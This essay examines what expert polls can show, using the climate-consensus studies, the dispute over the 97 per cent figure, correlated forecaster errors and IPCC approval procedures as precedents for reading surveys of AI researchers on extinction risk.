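# Climate-consensus and economist-panel polls as precedents for reading surveys of AI researchers

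## What agreement among experts can be evidence for

People often cite surveys of experts in public argument as a reason to believe something or to support a policy. In the best-known case, climate change, several teams have run consensus studies, which poll scientists or count published papers to find what share accepts a proposition. Economists have standing panels, in which a fixed group of named experts answers a series of questions. More recently, researchers have surveyed people who work on artificial intelligence about when machines will outdo humans and how likely this is to end in catastrophe. The weight these AI surveys deserve depends on what a survey of experts can be evidence of.

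The claims "97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet" and "the median AI researcher gives a 5 per cent chance of extinction" both turn up in public debate and sound alike, but their percentages measure different things. The 97 per cent is the share of a group that accepts a proposition. (The best-known version counted papers, not people. Cook, BaerbelW and colleagues (2026), looking back on it, give the result as 97 per cent of relevant climate papers.) The 5 per cent is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. Researchers were asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment (the "extinction question" for short), and their guesses are widely spread.

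A median does not measure agreement. If 101 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, the median is 5 per cent. It is also 5 per cent if 50 of them answer zero, one answers 5 and the other 50 answer 60, even though the field has then split into two camps and the mean is about 30. Nor does a median of 5 per cent mean that one researcher in twenty expects extinction. The share of scientists who agree with a statement does not measure how confident they are, since one who is 60 per cent sure and one who is 99.9 per cent sure may both tick "agree".

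### Three readings of a survey

People read expert surveys in three ways, and the same numbers can be good evidence under one reading and poor evidence under another.

A survey of experts can report an established finding. The respondents then pass on what existing evidence shows, which saves an outsider from reading the literature. Scientific consensus in this sense is agreement, among the researchers who study a question, that a stated proposition is established. This agreement carries weight because of the evidence behind it, so adding respondents doesn't strengthen the case if that evidence is weak.

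A survey can also be a forecast, in which respondents estimate something that nobody yet knows. In some fields, people can check whether such estimates tend to be right. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) compared the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of professional forecasters with actual economic outcomes. The combined forecasts missed by around 20 per cent on average, compared with 31 per cent for a standard statistical method and 15 per cent for the winning forecasters, though nobody knows beforehand who will win.

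A survey can also be read as a measure of a community's opinion. Read this way, it can be accurate even if the community is wrong. If half of a profession is worried about its own products, that is worth knowing whether or not the worry is sound. This reading requires only that the respondents resemble the rest of the profession and understood the question.

Trouble starts when someone gathers evidence fit for one reading and cites it under another.

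### When agreement points to truth

Experts may agree because they have all seen good evidence, or because they trust the same authority, share a prejudice or have a common opponent. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller asks what best explains their agreement. Shared knowledge has to be a better explanation than three others: the group got lucky, circumstances are misleading everyone in it, or its members decided to present a united view for reasons of their own. Leading American geneticists did the last of these in a 1956 report on atomic radiation, which hid major disagreements among them about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

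Miller names three conditions under which knowledge wins.

1. The parties share standards: the same rules of evidence, the same formalism, the same basic picture of what they are studying. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo seems to have failed here, since its agreed document left terms such as "family planning" open to different interpretations.
2. Varied lines of evidence all appear to point the same way. A guru's followers who repeat what the guru believes add nothing to it, an example Miller takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman.
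3. The group is socially diverse. Imagine a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, backed by several kinds of study, and then imagine learning that tobacco companies had paid for all of them.

Agreement can meet these conditions to varying degrees. If it fails them, the claim may still be true, but the agreement adds no reason to believe it beyond the experts' own reasons.

The evidence behind an agreement matters as well as the people who agree, because different pressures can push different people to the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers wrongly agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had patented antacids to sell. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with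 the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

An obvious objection to the diversity condition is that science shut out women and much of the world for most of its history and still produced good theories. Miller replies that some of those theories were worse founded than they seemed, because nobody involved thought of the alternatives. Biologists, for instance, long overlooked the active part that the egg plays in fertilisation. That's a fair reply, but it makes diversity a matter of degree, so the condition can't settle a particular case. The evidence condition is also hard for outsiders to apply, because judging whether the lines of evidence converge takes some of the expertise that trusting experts was supposed to make unnecessary.

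Miller discusses what the sociologist Steve Fuller calls an accidental consensus, in which each person reaches the same belief alone and for private reasons. Fuller's standard example is a random group of people answering a survey. The pollster hasn't checked that they understood the question in the same way, and rewording it might change the result. Miller accepts that an accidental consensus can't be a sign of knowledge. So a poll can detect agreement, but finding out why the respondents agree requires evidence from outside the poll.

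### A 95 per cent line, and what happened when its author ran a poll

In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher of science Peter Vickers (2022) proposes a test that outsiders can apply without weighing the evidence. He argues that a claim will never be overturned if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He holds that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met this standard. His examples of future-proof claims include the evolution of humans from fish and the spiral shape of the Milky Way.

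The historical part of the argument is hard to check because few polls of past scientists exist. To judge whether 95 per cent of a diverse community would have called the acid theory of ulcers a fact in 1970, someone has to reconstruct opinion at the time while knowing what later research found. That hindsight makes it tempting to decide that any community that got things wrong must have been too small or too uniform.

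Vickers's own polling raises a more direct problem for the number. In Vickers, Adamo and colleagues' *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (2024), a network of 30 philosophers and social scientists emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Each invitation normally came from an academic at the scientist's own institution. It led to a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, with five possible answers from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The aim was a high response rate, and 33.9 per cent of those invited answered, compared with 25 per cent for the leading climate survey that the paper cites.

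Agreement that a virus causes COVID-19 came to 93.2 per cent, so on a strict reading of the 95 per cent rule the claim does not count as a scientific fact.

That conclusion isn't warranted. The shortfall also can't be blamed on physicists answering outside their field, since 93.5 per cent of them agreed. The wording probably explains part of it. At Argentina's national research council only 78 per cent agreed, so the team polled the council again with a Spanish sentence that dropped "beyond reasonable doubt" and stated that scientific evidence shows that a virus causes the disease. Of the 143 people who replied, 142 agreed. This looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording a question differently without changing its substance, although the new sentence arguably also required less certainty.

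Agreement also fell as later replies came in. Halfway through the poll, with 4,505 answers in, it stood at 95.2 per cent, just above the threshold. Among the 2,302 people who answered later, it works out at about 89 per cent. If people who never answer resemble people who answer late, polls with low response rates may overstate agreement. That is a guess, but it is a reason to check the response rate before relying on the percentage.

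Vickers and colleagues themselves advise against treating any single percentage as the mark of consensus. They would use a result like 93 per cent as a baseline and compare later polls with it only if those polls used the same method. That seems right, and it greatly weakens the case for a fixed threshold. The network has grown to 80 institutions and about 50,000 researchers, but it was still looking for permanent funding, according to Linköping University (2025), one of the participants.

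### What a thousand forecasters are worth

Forecasts raise a separate problem that rewording the questions can't fix. Averaging many guesses is supposed to work because individual errors cancel. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) gives the classical conditions: the judgments should be largely unbiased and independent of one another. When people see each other's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the crowd can do worse.

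How much does dependence cost? Suppose each of n forecasters makes an error that is zero on average and has variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the sum of all the errors has n terms of size s², one for each forecaster, and n(n − 1) terms of size r × s², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average forecast:

s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

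If m forecasters were fully independent, the variance of their average would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent forecasters that the real group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calculates how many independent sources would provide as much information as a group of correlated ones, assuming their errors follow a joint normal distribution. For n equally accurate sources whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r, the equivalent number is m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). If r = 0.1, a correlation that most people would call weak, 1,000 forecasters provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

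| Forecasters | Worth, if r = 0.01 | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

At r = 0.1, going from a hundred respondents to a thousand buys less than one extra independent forecaster.

One way to see why is to split each error into a part that everyone shares and a part specific to the individual. Averaging removes the individual part but not the shared part, and the spread of answers in a survey reflects only the individual part. In this example, an analyst who computes a margin of error from that spread, as if the thousand respondents were independent, will get one about ten times too narrow. The formula also assumes that errors are zero on average, so if the whole field leans too high or too low, that bias adds further error.

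Real experts do share errors. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from specialists about uncertain quantities. The 698 experts had given ranges for 586 quantities whose true values could be checked. Cooke measured where the true values fell within each expert's ranges and found a mean correlation between experts of 0.39. This isn't quite the r of the formula, but if forecast errors were correlated to the same degree, no panel of any size would be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent experts. Agreement within a panel also didn't predict how well the panel would do. Experts whose ranges caught or missed the truth along with their colleagues' did better in panels that were accurate overall and worse in inaccurate ones.

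None of this counts directly against reading a survey as a report of an established finding. A thousand scientists who all rely on the same temperature records aren't offering a thousand separate estimates, but they don't need to, because the independence that matters in that case is between the lines of evidence.

### Questions to put to each survey

Every survey starts from a sampling frame, the list from which researchers choose whom to invite, and the choice of list can determine the result. Vickers and colleagues remark that anyone who wants a very high figure for agreement on human-caused warming could ask only people who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The frame also supplies a denominator, which petitions lack. If 20,000 scientists answer a poll and 93 per cent agree, 1,400 do not, so a list of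 a thousand dissenting names is compatible with a very strong consensus.

What a poll of experts shows depends on exactly what it asked. Before the COVID-19 poll, Vickers tested a question about the colour of grass. According to the news site Coda Story, it set off a debate over whether colour belongs to objects or to perceivers, and the data were nearly worthless.

How much agreement among experts can show depends partly on what evidence they share. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) built a five-factor model of why judges' opinions move together, and the correlation among the cues the judges rely on was central. Judges whose cues overlap heavily will have overlapping opinions, even if they never speak to one another. When experts agree on a finding, a reader would therefore want to know how many different kinds of evidence lie behind their answers, and when they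 agree on a forecast, whether there is any evidence beyond arguments that everyone in the field has read.

It also matters whether anyone can check the answers. Economic forecasters find out within months or years whether they were right. Answers to the extinction question can't be tested this way, because if no catastrophe comes, a researcher who gave it a 1 per cent chance and one who gave it 20 per cent will both look sensible. The nearest substitute is to check how well the same people did on questions whose answers are now known, such as when AI systems would manage a particular task.

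## The studies behind the 97 per cent figure on climate change

Most of the percentages people quote for agreement among climate scientists come from seven studies published between 2004 and 2021. Three of them arrived at 97 per cent: a 2009 poll of Earth scientists, a 2010 tally of people who had signed public statements, and a 2013 count of research papers. The match is partly a coincidence, because the three teams counted different things and didn't all test the same proposition.

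### Seventy-five out of seventy-seven

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a two-minute online survey. About 31 per cent (3,146 people) took it, nine in ten of them at American institutions. The 97 per cent figure comes from their question about whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing mean global temperatures. Of everyone who took part, 82 per cent said yes.

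The 97 per cent figure comes from a much smaller group, the 79 respondents Doran and Zimmerman picked out because they named climate science as their field and had written more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Of these, 77 answered the question and 75 said yes, which is 97.4 per cent. If one of the 75 had said no, the figure would have been 96.1 per cent. If the 77 had been a random sample of all such specialists, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 91 per cent to nearly 100.

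The 97 per cent figure is known around the world but is based on only 77 people. That is a fairer criticism than saying that the 75 who said yes were only 2.4 per cent of the 3,146 respondents, since about four in five of the others also said yes.

William Anderegg and colleagues got their 97 per cent figure in 2010 from public statements about climate change, without surveying anyone. They took 1,372 people who had signed such statements, for or against the mainstream view, and ranked them by how much they had published on climate. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016) give the results in *Consensus on consensus*, a review of the literature. Of all the signatories, 66 per cent accepted that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming in the second half of the twentieth century, compared with 97 to 98 per cent of the 200 most published. People who sign public statements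 tend to feel strongly, so the 66 per cent is a poor guide to the views of scientists in general and mostly reflects how many names each side had gathered.

### What to do with papers that take no position

Counting papers avoids the problem of who chooses to answer a survey, but it creates another, because most papers on climate change never mention what causes it.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes ran the first well-known count in 2004. Scientific societies had stated that humans were changing the climate, and she wanted to check whether those statements hid dissent among researchers. She reviewed 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 and found none that disagreed with the consensus. She classified 75 per cent as accepting it, explicitly or implicitly, and 25 per cent as taking no position. Her article gave the search phrase as "climate change", but an erratum in the journal *Science*,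 *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005), changed it to "global climate change", which matches far fewer papers.

Oreskes counted papers about the impacts of climate change, or about ways to limit it, as implicit acceptance. John Cook and colleagues later rated 894 papers from the same search and years under stricter rules. They also found no rejections, but they classed only 28 per cent as endorsements and 72 per cent as taking no position. Her finding of no rejections therefore held up, but her 75 per cent figure for acceptance depended on how she classified papers that did not state a position.

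That later exercise was part of the 2013 count behind the best-known 97 per cent figure. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate science, rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two people rated each abstract, seeing only its title and text, on a scale from 1 (humans are the main cause of recent warming) to 7 (humans cause less than half of it). They initially disagreed on about a third of the abstracts. After comparing notes, they still disagreed on 16 per cent, and a third person settled those.

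The raters found 3,896 abstracts that endorsed human-caused warming and 78 that rejected it. They put the other 7,970 in the middle of the scale. The team rechecked 1,000 of these and found 5 that called the cause uncertain, so it estimated that 40 of the 7,970 did so and that the remaining 7,930 took no position. The 97 per cent figure is 3,896 divided by 4,014, the number of abstracts left after excluding the two thirds that took no position.

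Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for papers added to the same database between 2012 and November 2020. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125 and discarded 282 that weren't about climate science. Four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical. The table shows both counts under four rules, calculated from the number of abstracts at each rating.

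| Rule | 2013 count | 2021 count |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as no endorsement | 3,896 of 11,944 (33%) | 845 of 2,718 (31%) |
| Silent papers left out | 3,896 of 4,014 (97.1%) | 845 of 849 (99.5%) |
| Silence counts as agreement | 11,826 of 11,944 (99.0%) | 2,714 of 2,718 (99.85%) |
| Only papers that put the human share above or below half | 64 of 73 (88%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The same pile of papers yields anything from a third to nearly all of them. Which rule is right?

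The first rule is hard to defend. James Powell, whose argument Lynas and colleagues take up, pointed out that hardly anyone who writes about plate tectonics explicitly endorses it, so under this rule there would be no consensus on that either. Lynas and colleagues prefer the third rule, partly because researchers who doubted that humans were changing the climate would be unlikely to publish many studies of the effects without mentioning their doubts. That is plausible for papers on impacts, but much less so for a paper on measuring the thickness of polar ice by radar, whose authors had no reason to mention causes whatever they believed. Leaving silent papers out seems the least bad choice, because it credits nobody with an opinion they didn't express.

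Cook's team also emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers, based on the full text rather than the abstract. The 1,200 who replied rated 2,142 papers. They judged that more than half of the papers whose abstracts took no position did endorse human-caused warming. Among all the papers they rated as taking a position, 97.2 per cent endorsed it. Only 14 per cent of the authors replied, so the result supports the 97 per cent figure but doesn't settle it.

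Lynas and colleagues also searched for sceptical papers directly. They scored all 88,125 papers on words that had been more common in sceptical papers than in others, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and read the top 1,000. They found 28 sceptical papers, 12 of them in the first 50. Including those from the random sample, the total was 31. Scaling up the random sample suggests that the full set contained about 120, or one paper in 700, with a wide margin of error. The keyword search therefore probably missed most of them.

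### Richard Tol's objections

The economist Richard Tol made the most detailed criticism of the 2013 count. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), he wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct", but he thought that Cook's team had failed to show it.

He first questioned the sample. When he reran the search in May 2013, it returned 13,458 papers with the word "global" required before "climate change" and 53,359 without it. The narrower search missed some kinds of paper that tend to endorse human causes and included too many of others, so he couldn't tell which way it was biased. He was right that the word mattered. Lynas and colleagues dropped it and report that a search like the one in 2013 would have missed most of the sceptical papers they found, though their final percentage was still higher than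 Cook's.

Tol also distrusted the raters. Twelve of them had done an average of 1,922 ratings each, and he suspected fatigue. The average rating drifted during the project, and seven authors, including Tol, had disagreed with the ratings of their own papers. He asked for data on who had rated what and when, but Cook's team refused, saying that releasing more would compromise the raters' anonymity. In *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) show that the average rating mostly tracked how many abstracts that took no position happened to come up. When they ran Tol's tests on the share of endorsements instead, the drift disappeared. This answers the point about drift well, but it doesn't address possible bias from the raters' own views, since they all accepted human-caused warming, as the 2013 paper acknowledged. The authors'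 ratings of their own papers are a better defence against that concern.

The most quoted part of the dispute is Tol's claim that the real figure was 91 per cent. He got there in three steps.

1. From how often the raters had disagreed, he estimated that 6.7 per cent of the final ratings were still wrong.
2. When raters had settled their disagreements, the ratings had moved, on average, towards rejection.
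3. He corrected the remaining errors by moving them in the same way, whatever rating they started from.

The third step is the mistake. Nearly 8,000 abstracts took no position, and only 78 rejected human causes. If even a small share of the neutral abstracts is wrongly reclassified as rejections, the errors can outnumber the real rejections. Tol's correction turned 293 neutral abstracts into rejections. Cook and colleagues found that when raters had disagreed about neutral abstracts, only 1.8 per cent of the disagreements had ended in a rejection. Applying the same error rate with the observed pattern of reclassification changed the 97.1 per cent figure by less than 0.2 percentage points.

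Tol's objection about relevance is much better. Most of the papers in the count weren't about the causes of warming. An expert on carbon taxes who assumes that emissions warm the planet is relying on climate scientists, so the expert's paper adds no evidence. About four fifths of the endorsing abstracts, 3,147 of 3,896, were on impacts or on cutting emissions. Of the papers that took a position, 99.4 per cent of those on impacts or cutting emissions endorsed human causes, compared with 92.8 per cent of those on methods or past climates. Tol also showed that neither share had clearly risen over time. The overall figure had risen gradually because papers on impacts and cutting emissions made up a growing share of the total.

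This means the 97 per cent is largely a measure of how far the wider field trusts the specialists.

Two years later, Tol's *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) compared earlier surveys, in which agreement ranged from 7 to 100 per cent. Cook and colleagues point out that the 7 per cent came from a group selected for being unconvinced. Tol's tone had softened by then, and his abstract concludes that clearing up the remaining questions about procedure would establish the 2013 paper as "our best estimate of the consensus".

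### Agreement rises with expertise

Tol's low figures came from pooling specialists with non-specialists. The 2016 review compared the two groups separately. These are the surveys in it that give figures for both.

| Group and year | Proposition | Everyone | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of US meteorological and geophysical societies, 1991 | Human-induced greenhouse warming is occurring | 66% of 400 | 67% of 97 |
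| Earth scientists, 2009 | Human activity is a significant factor | 82% of 3,146 | 97% of 77 |
| Climate researchers, 2012 | Human greenhouse gases caused over half of the warming | 84% of 1,461 | 89% of 623 |
| American Meteorological Society, 2013 | Humans have contributed | 73% of 1,821 | 93% of 124 |
| Scientists at large US universities, 2014 | It has warmed, and human activity is a significant factor | 92% of 698 | 97% of 306 |
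| American Association for the Advancement of Science, 2015 | Warming is mostly due to human activity | 87% of 3,748 | 93% of 132 |

PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, deliberately included critics in its 2012 survey. It invited about 6,550 people, including about 200 who had signed statements against mainstream climate science, and 1,868 people answered the first question (PBL, 2015). Signatories made up almost 5 per cent of the respondents, and about half of them had published on climate only outside the peer-reviewed literature. Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues report in *Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming* that 90 per cent of respondents with more than ten peer-reviewed climate papers called human greenhouse gases the dominant driver of recent warming.

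This survey's result also depends on the denominator, because the 84 per cent in the table leaves out about 400 respondents who took no position on the size of the human share. Including them lowers the figure to about 66 per cent. Unlike a paper that takes no position, a respondent who declines to take one has at least seen the question, so the lower figure reflects a fair number of researchers in the wider field who didn't feel able to estimate the share.

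Doran and a new team followed up his original poll in *Consensus revisited* (Myers et al., 2021). Of 153 climate experts whose expertise they had confirmed independently, 98.7 per cent said the Earth was getting warmer mostly because of human activity. All of those who had published at least 20 climate papers between 2015 and 2019 agreed. "Mostly" is a stricter standard than the "significant contributing factor" in the 2009 poll.

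Agreement rises with climate expertise, and this pattern matters more than any single percentage because a headline figure depends on who counts as an expert. In the 2009 poll, the figure was 82 per cent among all Earth scientists, 97 per cent among climate specialists and 47 per cent among economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits. The pattern uses all of these groups, and it also bears on why people agree. If the evidence for a claim is good, the people who know it best should be the most convinced. If climate specialists had been less sure than geologists, a high overall percentage would have been a warning sign.

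A serious objection is that selection could also make agreement rise with expertise. Astrologers believe in astrology more than astronomers do, and nobody takes that as evidence for astrology. People who already think that humans are warming the planet may be more likely to study the subject. Journals may also reject dissenters' papers, which would lower their paper counts and drop them from the expert group. A single survey can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of selection.

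In 1991, researchers working on global warming were about as likely as other members of their societies to think it was under way. When another team put the same question to members of the same two societies in 2007, agreement had risen from 66 to 84 per cent. Among meteorologists, agreement rose from 64 per cent in Doran's first poll to 91 per cent in the follow-up, although the earlier figure rests on only 36 people. Non-specialists have been moving towards the specialists' view, as one would expect if the specialists had simply seen good evidence earlier, whereas astronomers have not moved towards the views of astrologers.

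In Tol's split of the abstracts, the papers closest to the question of causes had the lowest share of endorsements, but this doesn't show that specialists agree less. A paper arguing against human causes is by its nature about methods or past climates, so most of the rejections (58 of the 78) fall in those categories whatever most specialists think.

The studies are also less independent than they appear. Cook was an author of the 2013 count, the 2012 survey and the 2021 follow-up. The 2012 survey drew many of its names from the search used for the 2013 count, and others from a database that Anderegg had used. If those lists missed some group of scientists, several studies missed it. The Pew Research Center's poll of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science is a useful outside check because it used a different list. Its figure for working Earth scientists with doctorates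 was 93 per cent, which is a little below 97 but supports much the same conclusion.

### How much the proposition asserts

A different complaint is that scientists agree on something too weak to matter. Tol cites Andrew Montford, who wrote for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group critical of climate policy. Montford argued that the 2013 consensus is "rather shallow" because it is only that carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas and that humans have played some part in the warming.

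This is mostly fair as a description of the abstracts. Of the 3,896 endorsements, 2,910 were only implicit. A paper could count as an implicit endorsement by describing carbon storage in soil as important for limiting global warming. Another 922 affirmed human-caused warming without saying how much humans had caused. Only 64 said outright that humans were the main cause, so "97 per cent of papers say humans caused most of the warming" is wrong as a summary of the abstracts.

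Wording matters in polls as well. Among specialists in the American Meteorological Society, 93 per cent accepted that humans had contributed to the warming of the past 150 years, and 78 per cent attributed it mostly to humans. The higher figure also includes the 10 per cent who attributed the warming equally to humans and nature, and nearly all of a further 6 per cent who at first thought too little was known to tell. The researchers emailed this last group a follow-up question and counted those who then said that humans had contributed something.

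Still, the criticism doesn't apply to attribution, climate researchers' term for the stronger claim that human activity caused most of the observed recent warming. In the surveys of 2012, 2015 and 2021, whose questions all specified "over half" or "mostly", 89, 93 and 98.7 per cent of specialists agreed, respectively. Those surveys, rather than the count of abstracts, are the right source for a figure on attribution.

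Two people who attribute warming to human emissions can still favour different policies, because they can disagree about how much more warming is coming, how much harm it will do and what it is worth paying to avoid. Attribution does remove one argument against every policy to cut emissions, namely that emissions aren't the cause. (Whether publicising the percentage helps is a separate dispute; Tol thought that faulty counts only polarised people further.) Scientists become more hesitant as the questions get closer to what a planner needs. When PBL asked for a likely range of sea level rise by 2100, only about 60 per cent of those still taking the survey gave one, and some of them seem to have answered in metres when the form asked for centimetres.

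### Where climate scientists agreed less

Dennis Bray, a sociologist, and Hans von Storch, a climate scientist, have surveyed opinion on much more than the cause of warming. They began with 43 interviews, turned the recurring issues into a questionnaire, and ran it in 1996, 2003, 2008, 2013 and the winter of 2015–16. Most of the questions use a seven-point scale.

*The Bray and von Storch 5th International Survey of Climate Scientists 2015/2016* (Bray and von Storch, 2016) describes its sample as a convenience sample, meaning that the survey went to scientists whose addresses were easy to get. In this last round 651 of 3,879 people replied, about 17 per cent, and in 2013 only 286 of 4,491 did. The questions were also disputed. The NASA scientist Gavin Schmidt criticised the 2008 survey on the blog RealClimate two days before it closed, and its organisers complained about this in *A Response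 to RealClimate Concerning A New Survey of Climate Scientists* (Bray and von Storch, 2008). Cook and colleagues discount the first two rounds, in which 40 and then 53 per cent of respondents attributed climate change mostly to humans. The questions gave no time period, and even in 2008 more than a third of respondents took "climate change" to mean any change at any time for any reason.

The scale shows how strongly respondents were convinced, which a yes-or-no poll would have hidden. In the last round, 79 per cent gave the top score when asked how convinced they were that climate change, natural or not, was happening. Only 48 per cent did so when asked whether humans were or would be responsible for most of recent or near-future change. Another 40 per cent chose 5 or 6, so a journalist could truthfully report either that 87 per cent leaned towards human causes or that fewer than half were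 fully convinced. About 6 per cent were on the doubtful side of the midpoint.

*Models, manifestation and attribution of climate change* (von Storch and Bray, 2017), which covers all five survey rounds, reports that scientists' agreement on warming and its human cause rose strongly over the twenty years, while their ratings of climate models hardly changed. Respondents still had significant reservations about how the models handle clouds and rainfall.

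Agreement grew without any matching growth in faith in computer models, which counts against the idea that the consensus rests on that faith. The scientists' doubts about their models also make it less likely that they were just putting up a united front, as the geneticists of 1956 did. People doing that would have little reason to tell a pollster that their models are bad at simulating rain.

Von Storch and Bray suggest that agreement also grew because of repeated assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which drew on evidence about past climates and on statistical analysis of the temperature record. If they are right, many respondents were partly repeating what they had read in the same few reports, and the value of their agreement depends heavily on how good those reports were.

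## How climate agreement gained weight in policy

Von Storch and Bray credit the IPCC's assessments with part of the growth in agreement among climate scientists. The assessments also did much more than any poll to bring climate science into policy. Governments had adopted a climate treaty and approved a statement on human influence on the climate before anyone published a 97 per cent figure.

| Year | Governments and courts | Polls and counts of papers |
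|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Two UN bodies create the IPCC | |
| 1991 | | 66% of those polled in two US scientific societies say human-induced warming is occurring |
| 1992 | Countries adopt the UN climate convention | |
| 1995 | Governments approve the IPCC's first statement that humans have influenced the climate | |
| 1997 | The Kyoto Protocol sets emission targets for rich countries | |
| 2004 | | Oreskes finds no dissent in 928 abstracts |
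| 2007 | The US Supreme Court decides Massachusetts v. EPA | |
| 2009 | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds that greenhouse gases endanger the public | Doran and Zimmerman publish the first 97% |
| 2013 | | Cook and colleagues publish the best-known 97% |
| 2015 | Countries adopt the Paris Agreement | |

In 1990 the panel published its first assessment report, a review of the evidence written by appointed experts for governments. The report concluded that the warming so far was about as large as natural variation could produce, and that a stronger greenhouse effect was unlikely to be detected beyond doubt for a decade or more. Governments still adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change two years later. They agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for delay. Nearly every country joined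 the convention, although the 1991 poll had found only 66 per cent agreement, a figure that campaigners today would be unlikely to quote.

The convention committed rich countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for missing the target. Modest agreement among scientists was enough to support such weak commitments. The 97 per cent figure may still have helped with later, harder commitments, since the order of events doesn't rule that out.

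### What governments do when they approve a summary

An IPCC report takes several years, and governments take part at both ends of the process.

1. Member governments agree on an outline. They and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected bureau makes the selection.
2. The authors review published research and draft the chapters, and outside experts comment.
3. The authors revise the chapters and draft a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
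4. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.
5. Delegates and authors meet, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line. A sentence passes only when no government still objects, and the authors can refuse wording that their chapters don't support.

For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 review comments.

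Governments approve only the summary line by line. They accept the chapters as a whole, and errors can survive there. A chapter of the 2007 report, but not the summary, gave 2035 as a date by which Himalayan glaciers could disappear. The date had no sound basis, and the panel admitted the mistake in 2010.

Delegates approving the 1995 statement in Madrid argued at length over one word. The draft referred to an "appreciable" human influence on climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for something weaker, and the meeting settled on "discernible". Afterwards Benjamin Santer, lead author of the chapter behind the sentence, edited that chapter to answer late comments and match the format of the others. The physicist Frederick Seitz accused him in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting the review process. The accusation was wrong, because the panel's rules called for such edits, but a procedure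 in which diplomats approve a summary and scientists then adjust a chapter is easy to attack.

Approval adds political weight to the scientists' own agreement, because a government can't easily dispute a sentence at the next round of treaty talks if its own delegates were in the room and could have blocked it. Oil exporters approved the 1995 statement too. Their approval means something because they had strong reasons to withhold it, although it mostly shows that they couldn't find an objection the authors had to accept. A reluctant government hasn't approved a poll's findings, so it can complain about the sample, the wording or the people who ran it, much as Tol did with Cook's count.

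The commitment is political and has no legal force, and governments sometimes fail to honor it. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. A government can also leave, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from both the IPCC and the convention.

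Requiring everyone to agree also removes content, especially about who should do what. In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve an IPCC summary on cutting emissions. The economist Robert Stavins, who led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had removed about three quarters of the text drawn from his chapter because one country or another found that text controversial. IPCC summaries are therefore a much better guide to what scientists agree on about the climate than to what researchers think about policy.

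### What the polls were for

Governments already had the IPCC, but researchers still counted papers, mainly because of a long campaign to persuade the public that scientists disagreed. In 1991 the Western Fuels Association, an American coal-supply cooperative, spent $510,000 on advertising meant to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, stated the strategy most clearly in a 2002 memo that later leaked. He told his party that voters believed there was no scientific consensus on global warming and would change their views if they came to think the science was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He added that the scientific debate was closing against them but had not yet closed. In 2019 he told a group of Democratic senators that he had been wrong about climate change.

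The memo shows that an experienced pollster thought it was worth trying to influence perceived consensus, which is a layperson's estimate of the share of experts who agree. It is not evidence that the advice worked.

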